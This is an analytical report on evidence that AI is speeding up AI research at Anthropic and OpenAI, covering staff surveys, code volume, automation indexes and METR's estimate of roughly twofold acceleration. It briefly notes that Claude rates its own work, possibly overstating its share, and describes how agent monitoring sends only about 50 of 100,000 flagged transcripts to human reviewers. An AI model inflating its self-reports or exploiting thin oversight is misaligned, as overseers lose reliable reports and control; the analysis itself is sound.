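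A subtler bias comes from counting work that people would not otherwise have done. Anthropic's staff said in August 2025 that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work, which included dashboards, extra documentation and small tools. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, these extras made up about 16% of the total. The reported uplift of 1.5 would fall to about 1.26 if the extras were worthless, or to 1.38 if they were worth half as much as other work.

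The effect is larger when people count the time that AI saved on each task. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on experiments that AI does not speed up. With AI, the researcher spends 30 hours on experiments and 10 on dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The uplift on the original work is 1. The new mix of work would have taken 130 hours without AI and now takes 40, so its uplift is 3.25. If the dashboards are worth the same as 15 hours of experiments, the researcher produces the value of 45 hours of experiments in 40 hours, and the uplift that matters is about 1.1.

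METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys calculate uplift for the new mix of work. In METR's own survey, the speed figure was 1.5 to 2.1 times the value figures. Dividing a reported 4 by that ratio would give between 1.9 and 2.7. Anthropic's March question should have removed some of this bias because it was about projects that people would have worked on anyway. It may not have removed all of it, since people can still add extra tools and experiments to those projects.

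One of Anthropic's examples shows the difference between time saved and value. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced a class of software errors a thousandfold, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. Doing four years of work in one month is an uplift of 48 in time saved. But Anthropic lists these fixes among the work that would not have happened otherwise, so their value is the benefit of having fewer errors, which may be far less than the cost of four years of an engineer's time. Time saved can also understate value when AI makes possible a project worth more than anything the person could have done before.

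METR looked closely at the seven people in its survey who gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could inspect public results for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not match what it knew of current agents. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. It could not judge the remaining two.

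Enthusiasts may also be more likely to answer surveys. For the August 2025 survey, Anthropic got 68 responses from open posts on Slack and 64 by messaging 207 people directly, a response rate of 31%. If productivity rose 50% among the people who replied to the message and 20% among those who didn't, the average gain for everyone messaged was 29%. METR's survey has the same weakness, because only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Anthropic's survey also wasn't anonymous, which could have made employees more positive about their company's product.

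Keen AI users answer surveys but refuse trial work that must be done without AI, so selection raises survey estimates of the productivity uplift and lowers trial estimates. For the same tools and kinds of work, the true uplift probably lies between the two.

Working at an AI company also seems to affect how much time people say AI saves them. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked about tasks that AI suits well. Among Anthropic's staff, 59% said that such a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Anthropic's staff may have better tools and more suitable work, so they aren't necessarily exaggerating. But a fourfold speedup on the most suitable tasks produces a much smaller speedup across a whole job. If those tasks used to fill half the week, the whole job would go 1.6 times as fast.

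METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in its survey. METR leans towards the view that knowing about the 2025 trial made their estimates more accurate, but it may instead have made them too cautious, or their work may differ from that of the other groups.

The biases that surveys have measured can be applied to Anthropic's two latest figures:

| Correction | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
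|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12 |
| Misjudged time, as in the 2025 trial | 2.7 | 8 |
| Speed mistaken for value, as in METR's survey | 1.9–2.7 | 5.6–8 |
| Both | 1.3–1.8 | 3.8–5.4 |

Applying both corrections may be too harsh, because people could have counted the same error twice, but neither correction allows for enthusiasts answering.

A calculation from company records gives a similar figure for the spring. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the eightfold increase in code that Anthropic's staff merged to estimate the uplift to research as a whole. If each line is as useful as before, standard economic models imply an uplift above 2, or about 2.8 if researchers spend half their time coding. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agree. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more code for each hour of forecast work when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become longer to the same degree,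 the eightfold increase falls to 5.4-fold and the 2.8 estimate falls to about 2.3.

A 1.5- to 3-fold uplift for Anthropic's researchers in spring 2026 fits this evidence better than a 4-fold uplift. That range includes the 1.6-fold estimate Todd cited at the time.

### Whether the rise is better evidence than the level

If staff always overstate their uplift by the same factor, the error cancels when one poll is compared with the next. If they report an uplift of 4 and later 12, their true uplift has tripled, even if neither true value is known. The rise therefore deserves more attention than the level, provided the polls are similar and the bias is stable.

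The earlier polls differ too much to compare directly. In the August 2025 survey, engineers and researchers answered a question about productivity, and the reported result was a mean. The November figures came from a handful of heavy users. In the March poll, research staff answered a question about output, and the reported result was a median. The increase from 1.5 to 4 therefore reflects changes in the question and in who answered, as well as real change. The March and autumn 2026 results are more comparable, provided that similar people answered much the same question in the Slack polls.

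The bias could also grow as models improve, because fewer people remember what working without AI was like and the temptation to count low-value work grows. One Anthropic employee said in the spring that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. In the dashboard example, suppose a better model lets the researcher build twice as many dashboards in the same 10 hours, but the extra ones are worth only five more hours of experiments. The uplift for the new mix of work rises 77%, from 3.25 to 5.75, while the value delivered rises 11%.

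Other evidence also shows uplift rising, but mostly more slowly. Respondents to METR's survey put the value of AI at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, about a 1.5-fold increase, and expected only 2.5 by March 2027. The 1.3 figure comes from memory and looks too high, since METR's first trial measured a slowdown with tools from the same months. Between METR's two trials, the central estimate rose from 0.84 for the original group to 1.22 for the developers who returned, also about 1.5-fold. The missing tasks probably made the later figure too low. The 1.8-fold gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 is the best evidence for 2026 because people were randomly assigned a model, though it covers only one task.

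Uplift at Anthropic has therefore almost certainly risen since March, and it may well have doubled. It could have tripled, because the company's researchers get new models early and have reorganised their work around them, but the polls alone do not establish that. Doubling the spring range gives an uplift of 3 to 6 by the autumn, which overlaps with most of the corrected values for 12. Under Cotra's square-root rule, software would then improve about 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast. Growth in training compute accounts for the other half of progress in her calculation, so overall progress would be about 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast, somewhat less than the doubling that METR estimated.

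## Company records of how models are used to build models

Staff estimates depend on memory and on guesses about how long work would have taken without AI. Company records avoid both problems because computers log how long agents run, how much code enters the codebase and how many experiments start. The logs also cover people who never answer surveys. But an hour of agent time or a line of code can contribute a lot to the next model or nothing, and it is hard to tell which from a log.

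### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. OpenAI defines such an intern as a system that can handle clearly specified tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much help the system may get, so outsiders can't check the claim directly. The usage figures OpenAI published with the announcement are more informative.

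At the start of 2026, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year. One in ten used more than $7,000 a day. Before June, agents across the research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour.

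The 3.1 workdays in that ratio are about 25 hours, which is roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher. The ratio doesn't show that OpenAI has in effect quadrupled its research staff. Agents often work faster than people, but their running time also includes failed attempts and results that nobody uses. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

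At OpenAI, the number of experiments per person running them rose through 2026, and in August it was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's growing supply of compute could explain much of the increase.

OpenAI's most persuasive evidence is that its researchers now ask colleagues for help less often. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments were failing. Attendance has dropped, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel have also fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people that has taken over the questions. Waiting for a colleague's help delays research, and agents seem to have removed much of that delay. OpenAI doesn't say how much time researchers used to lose this way, so the saving could be small.

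Between January and July, agents' success rates generally rose on the researchers' tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If interventions come at a steady rate and half of six-hour tasks need none, only about 1% of 40-hour tasks would need none. The newest agents probably need less help than this average suggests, but an agent that needs correcting about once per day's worth of human work still needs someone available to correct it.

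OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects compute to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. OpenAI sells the agents, so it has a commercial interest in these figures. In *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can do with more capable models, OpenAI repeats the 3.1 ratio as an example.

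### Anthropic's code

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. By May 2026, it wrote over 80%. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because it cannot trace every line Claude wrote and because other software generated some of the remaining lines. Other published figures cover different code. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes a range of 70–90% for code used to develop future models, and Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code.

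Claude's share of output is a poor measure of speed. An 80% share could mean that output has risen fivefold, with people writing as much as before and Claude adding four times that amount, or that output hasn't changed, with Claude replacing four fifths of what people used to write.

The amount of code per person is therefore a more useful measure. At Anthropic it was flat from 2021 to 2024, then reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

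Code output is growing quickly outside AI companies too. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Some of these commits came from new users, but it is hard to believe that the world is producing 14 times as much useful software.

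Code written by agents at Anthropic does not seem to be worse than code written by people. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study by Wilmers and colleagues, reports that engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often. The study compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that adopters added much more code afterwards. The engineers chose when to adopt, though, so timing may explain part of that increase. Low deletion rates are weaker evidence of quality if people no longer have time to read the code.

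Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic gives the example of a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two to three days. The 76% is less certain than the example, because another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

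### What eight times the code implies

Kwa estimated in July 2026 that eight times the code implies about 2.8 times the research. The estimate uses a simple model, again a Cobb-Douglas function, in which coding originally takes half of a researcher's time. Research output is the square root of the product of code and everything else a researcher does, so if AI helps only with code, output rises by a factor of √8.

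It might seem that this result depends on how well code can substitute for other work such as thinking and reading results. Kwa found that it hardly does, because researchers decide how much of their time to spend coding. The table follows from Kwa's model with half of the time originally spent on code:

| Substitution between code and other work (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Research uplift |
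|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (good) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

When coding is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers respond to faster coding by moving their time to that other work, so code output can rise eightfold only if coding has become very fast. When it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding and a much smaller speed-up is enough, and the two effects nearly cancel.

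In the model, if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, instant coding would free the half of researchers' time that goes to coding, so their other work could at most double. They would then need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code, taken at face value, therefore counts against the strictest version of Amdahl's law within a researcher's job.

Kwa infers that the code must be valuable because people would not waste time writing code that adds little. A commenter replied that one could equally assume that research does need its inputs in nearly fixed proportions, and infer that people are writing far more code than helps. The same commenter pointed out that much of Anthropic's new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code, which win customers but may do little for the next model. People may also write more code because others can see and count it.

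Another developer in the discussion described agents making many small changes that nobody would have bothered with before. That developer's company could test product ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before.

Verbosity is easier to correct for. Kwa found that ten developers in METR's first trial wrote about 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing eight by these values and taking square roots gives an uplift of about 2.1, with a range of 1.8 to 2.6. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains most of the increase, since Claude already wrote the majority of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was only 2.5 times the old level. This is a good argument about the rise since then, provided newer models are not much wordier than older ones.

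Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thinks that so much cannot be inferred from a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it is worth very little, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. The square-root formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Another commenter proposed a simple check, which Anthropic could run on its own code: take large samples written by people and by AI, have a model delete every line it can without changing what the code does, and compare how much of each remains.

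Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, which would not double the pace of research, because compute matters as well. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a rule in which research output grows with the 0.55 power of labour. Under this rule, an uplift of 1.6 speeds up research by a factor of 1.3, an uplift of 2.8 speeds it up by a factor of 1.8, and doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5. Rush's objection is strong, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the code serves research.

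### Epoch's automation levels

Counting code gives no idea which parts of research AI has taken over. Epoch AI designed its task list of June 2026 to fill this gap, because the US government's catalogue is far too broad. The catalogue describes research computer scientists with 15 tasks, one of which is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch's list has entries for tasks such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. Epoch split a task wherever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at different times. It tried to be especially detailed about decisions that need research taste, such as whether to scale up a training method. It then rated each task:

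| Level | AI's role |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up |
| AL2 | AI assists with parts of the task, while a person mostly does the work and reviews everything |
| AL3 | AI collaborates, doing large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| AL4 | AI leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
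| AL5 | AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

Epoch calls its ratings quite subjective. It also warns that the list describes how people do research today. AI systems might not need some of the tasks, such as writing memos that summarise results for colleagues, and they might make progress in ways that look nothing like current research. Full RSI may therefore not require automating every task on the list.

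### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic used Epoch's scale to measure its own work. Its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result as something the public and governments could track. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of which are the most specific categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

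In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The share of work at AL4 or above rose from 1% to 26% in six months, but the underlying change was probably less sudden than those figures suggest. If the ratings form a bell curve, with 90% of the work at AL3 or above and 26% at AL4 or above, the standard deviation is about half a level. The average would then have risen by about 0.9 of a level, which is fast but much less dramatic than a 26-fold increase. The same curve would put only about 0.5% of the work at AL5, or two of the 378 categories, so finding none there is not evidence of a barrier between AL4 and AL5, or that the last step will be easy.

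Claude's ratings of its own work are an obvious weakness. A person makes the decisions at AL3 and corrects and approves at AL4, but records may not show which happened, because much of the human contribution is thinking and talking, which leave fewer traces than an agent's actions. If Claude wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share led by AI would be about 19%, and if it wrongly rated one in five, 10%.

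The February figure makes errors that large less likely. If the work followed the same bell curve in February, about a third of it would already have been at AL3. Wrongly rating a tenth of that third as AL4 would have put at least 3% of all the work at AL4, but the index had less than 1% there. This check works only if Claude rated both months in the same way and the records were equally complete.

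The share of work that AI leads also depends on how much weight each task gets. If AI leads a quarter of all categories, and these take up 10% of people's hours and 60% of agents' hours, its share could be given as 25%, 10% or 60%. For predicting RSI, the best weight would be how long each task delays the next model. A one-hour decision that holds up a month of training would then count for much more than a week of routine coding.

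AI also changes which tasks exist. For this reason, a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure. Anthropic's sample comes from July 2026, when staff were already doing many things only because Claude made them easy. If Claude leads those new tasks, the index can rise even if people still do all the work they did before.

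The compute figures Anthropic published with the index suggest that AI leads a smaller share of the work most relevant to RSI than of safety research. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026) reports that in one week of July, safety research used 6% of all compute for AI research and development, but 12% of the compute for AI-led work. Compute spent on safety research was about twice as likely to go to AI-led work as other compute. One week is a small sample, and a few large training runs directed by people could produce this difference.

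Park notes that outsiders would need a shared method to check the index, and either a third party or another company's model to test Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. An easy first step would be to have people rate a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

Epoch's tests of models on its own work show why the difference between AL4 and AL5 matters. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standard Epoch expects of people. A result like this is compatible with AL4 because a supervisor could correct the errors, but a system without a supervisor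 would pass them on to the next step.

### What other developers have disclosed

Google has published figures for savings rather than usage. AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity and 1% of Gemini's training time. These savings are small, but they are easier to interpret than any count of agents or code because they measure resources used to build a model. MiniMax says its model does 30–50% of the daily work of improving itself. That figure resembles Anthropic's index, but MiniMax doesn't give comparable detail about tasks and levels. The only evidence from xAI is Musk's remark in March that the process was not yet fully automated.

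The ratios that companies publish are hard to compare. According to the Korean summary of the Anthropic study, agents started by Anthropic's research staff worked 19 hours in August for every hour the staff worked. OpenAI's ratio for the same month was 3.1. Anthropic's researchers may use agents more, but different definitions could easily produce a gap this large. For example, an agent that waits for instructions 80% of the time works for only 3.8 of every 19 hours it is open.

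### Where the extra output may go

In Anthropic's interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. The share of "meta-work" (managing agents and building tools to track them) rose from 10% to 22%. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, adds that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

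Idle agents matter less than they seem to. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, and a company might sensibly start ten agents so that one is ready whenever a researcher is free. But if people's attention already limits output, adding agents will raise output little until they need less attention.

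Anthropic has already automated much of its monitoring of agents for dangerous behaviour. IT之家 reports that automatic systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. Human review therefore does little to slow agents down at present. It could slow them down if the company decided it needed more human review, since having people read even 1% of the flagged transcripts would require 20 times as much reviewing.

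Limited compute can also reduce the gain. A researcher with ten agents may design ten times as many experiments, but without more chips, most of those experiments must wait or run at a smaller scale. Choosing which to run then takes judgement. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than it has the capacity to pursue.

Anthropic's hiring suggests that it considers judgement scarcer than the ability to implement ideas. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of its new technical hires, and Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical knowledge and implementation. Companies have less reason to exaggerate in hiring decisions than in public statements, because hiring mistakes cost them money. The change supports the view that AI has made implementation much easier, and suggests that Anthropic does not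 expect AI to replace its senior researchers' judgement right away. However, a company would still hire people for the next year or two even if it expected full automation after that.

None of these records can show how much faster models are improving. METR (2026) notes that AI's contributions are hard to compare with human effort and that companies tend to report successes. Measuring the growth of capabilities avoids both problems, but it is possible only after the new models exist, and it doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of people and compute. The best evidence may also be private. When METR examined Anthropic's internal data in October, the company redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

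## Measured acceleration at Anthropic

METR's team saw that private evidence. On 5 November 2026 it published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Premise 2 holds only if progress sped up and AI caused much of the speed-up. The public evidence for the speed-up is decent, but the case that AI caused much of it depends mostly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

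### How an index turns many benchmarks into one score

Measuring the speed of progress requires a scale that covers models from several years. A single benchmark rarely does, because it is usually too hard for the old models or too easy for the new ones. A capability index solves this by combining many benchmarks. The best known is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI).

The method behind it, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) spells it out for an index of mathematics benchmarks. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

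p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit more ability raises its success rate to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. Two models that took entirely different tests can then share a scale, as long as enough other models took both.

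Epoch AI sets the index's arbitrary scale so that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those models came out a little over a year apart, so 20 points is roughly a year's progress at the frontier in that period. The slope of an index is the number of points gained per year.

AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, and includes Epoch AI's public data, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how the index works. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable to scores on the public index. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a break date and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. If its models gained 10 points a year before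 the break and 19 a year after it, the acceleration factor is 1.9. The size of a point doesn't affect this ratio, as long as points are the same size at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

### What METR examined

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR also reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, along with Anthropic's analyses of its speed-up and its forecasts for a future model.

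The benchmark data included models that Anthropic had not released, and METR could also see when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers this date one of the most useful in the assessment, because a model can help with research for months before its public release, or even if it is never released. Someone who follows only public releases would date progress too late and miss some of it.

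METR based its estimate on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models, so any error in how Anthropic ran its tests would carry over into the estimate. METR did not test the models itself or ask to. Anthropic could decline requests for information. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion.

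METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mainly to analyse data, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised a company's redactions.

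METR is unlikely, at least, to have been biased towards finding what it expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### The estimates

In its main analysis, METR put the break in October 2025 and compared the slopes before and after it. METR also analysed the index in other ways, and combined all the results with evidence it could not publish.

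| What METR estimated | Acceleration factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 (95% interval) |
| AECI, under other analysis choices | | 1.1–2.9 |
| AECI, with all developers' models | 1.4 | |
| Overall judgement on well-specified tasks | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old rate, so it made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

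Such an assumption can matter this much because nobody can observe difficulty directly. Suppose a company's best model scores 100, then 110 a year later and 129 a year after that. Progress seems to have sped up by a factor of 1.9. But if the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, the last 19 points might be worth only 12 of the earlier ones, and the factor drops to 1.2. The models rank in the same order in both cases. Time horizons have a similar weakness, as Fithian's finding about the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes showed. Every alternative that METR tried still gave a factor above 1, so some acceleration is much more likely than none.

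The factor of 1.4 for all developers, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone, has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores, which would make the later climb look too steep and mean the true factor is lower than 1.9. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would inflate their scores, distort the comparison, and make the factor from Anthropic's models alone the better guide.

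Most of the METR team settled on an estimate of about 2. The public figures alone would support a slightly lower estimate, perhaps 1.4 to 1.9, so the unpublished evidence must have persuaded them that the benchmark result was not a fluke.

News coverage tended to simplify the finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year ago. METR compared the pace with the average between March 2024 and October 2025, and covered only tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result.

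### One jump or a faster trend

In the spring of 2026, the case for an acceleration rested largely on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had fitted a line through its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a gain of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above it, within the normal error. One could reasonably conclude from these figures that Anthropic had made one unusually good model and that its underlying pace had not changed.

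An obvious explanation for the jump was the model's size. Leaks before the release described a new tier of models, larger than the Opus models. The jump would not have required an enormous increase in training compute. If compute and better methods each supply half of progress, and compute normally grows fourfold a year, a model trained with about 3.3 times the compute the trend called for would be 5.8 points ahead with no change in the quality of the research. Later models would fall back towards the old pace as their compute returned to trend.

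The unreleased models make both explanations less likely. A single jump raises the average rate of progress less as time passes. Six months after October 2025, the old trend would have produced 6.8 points, so a jump of 5.8 points makes progress look 1.85 times as fast. After twelve months, the old trend would have produced 13.6 points, and the same jump gives a factor of only 1.4. To reach 1.9 after a full year, Anthropic's best model would have to be 12.2 points above the old trend, which would require a second gain of about the same size.

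Mowshowitz reports that the estimate was about 1.7 in the system card for a recent Haiku model, the smallest kind of Claude, and rose to about 1.9 once METR included the latest internal models. METR also thought the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. Points at the top of the scale may still be too small, and the second gain may be partly an illusion, since METR's lower estimates also fit the data.

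METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is easier to rule out for a whole year than for one model. Under the same assumptions, compute could double the overall pace by itself only if its logarithm grew three times as fast as before. A company that had been quadrupling its training compute each year would have had to increase it 64-fold in a year. METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and is unlikely to have missed such an increase.

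Training compute still contributes a great deal to progress, but it also contributed to the earlier pace. It could explain a change in pace only if its growth rate had changed.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Progress across the industry had sped up once before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the public index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. AI agents were far too weak in 2024 to have caused either acceleration by helping with research.

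The likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI compared eight growth curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. The best overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. For any one measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

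In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist used this history to question METR's explanation. On the public index, the speed-up of 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI, which then led the industry for a while. Anthropic's models show no speed-up until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled and then stayed about constant, much as OpenAI's had. If AI assistance had added a second speed-up to the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as its original trend. It isn't, and each company sped up only once. So perhaps Anthropic simply began training reasoning models on a large scale later than OpenAI did.

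This is a good objection, and it fits the 1.4 that METR found for all developers. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's old pace was only a little faster than OpenAI's before 2024. If both then doubled, Anthropic's pace today would be only a little faster than OpenAI's has been since 2024, so the acceleration would be large for Anthropic but modest for the industry.

The timing weakens this reading but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025, eight months before the break. Reinforcement learning may have changed the slope only after reaching a much larger scale, but that argument depends on when Anthropic scaled it up, which outsiders don't know.

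OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on coding agents, so if agents caused Anthropic's speed-up, OpenAI should speed up a second time. No second speed-up has appeared so far, which counts slightly against METR's explanation. The hours that agents ran at OpenAI first exceeded the hours that people worked in June 2026, and models that benefited from that work would have had little time to appear on a public index.

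METR accepts part of the objection. It thinks other causes probably mattered a lot at the start, in late 2025, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI only as of October 2026. The two views differ mainly over what kept the pace high during 2026. Anthropic's slope should have stayed constant since the break if nostalgebraist is right, and should keep rising if AI is providing a growing share of the research. Twelve months of data from a few models cannot show which is happening.

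A change of leader can also make an industry appear to accelerate when no company has. In Todd's example, the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Revenue is a poor measure of capability, but it is one of the few that does not come from benchmarks, and Anthropic's revenue growth showed no clear acceleration by the spring.

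### Tuning to benchmarks

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) lists overfitting among the reasons METR gives why its estimate might be too high. A model is overfitted to a benchmark when training has raised its score more than its ability. Overfitting could explain an acceleration only if it got worse after October 2025, because inflating every score by the same amount would not change the rate of progress.

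Most of the tests behind AECI are internal, so other companies cannot train on them. But Anthropic's own researchers see the scores all the time and may choose training methods that raise them. Still, nostalgebraist finds the same break on the public index, so the break is not limited to the tests Anthropic chose.

Training could also produce real skills that are narrower than the index suggests. Progress sped up on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's April analysis: the public index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth measure, based on the machine learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers had not trained for much. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from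 before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change, but the result suggests that the faster pace may not extend far beyond the kinds of task that companies train models on.

The measured acceleration is harder to judge because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, as METR notes. The later slope depends on the newest models, and their scores depend on a shrinking number of hard tasks. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues had the same difficulty with public models, and the title of their paper ends "and are getting harder to measure".

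### How much of the acceleration AI explains

METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR gave little weight to the staff polls that showed an average uplift of 12, because people had answered by clicking emoji on Slack.

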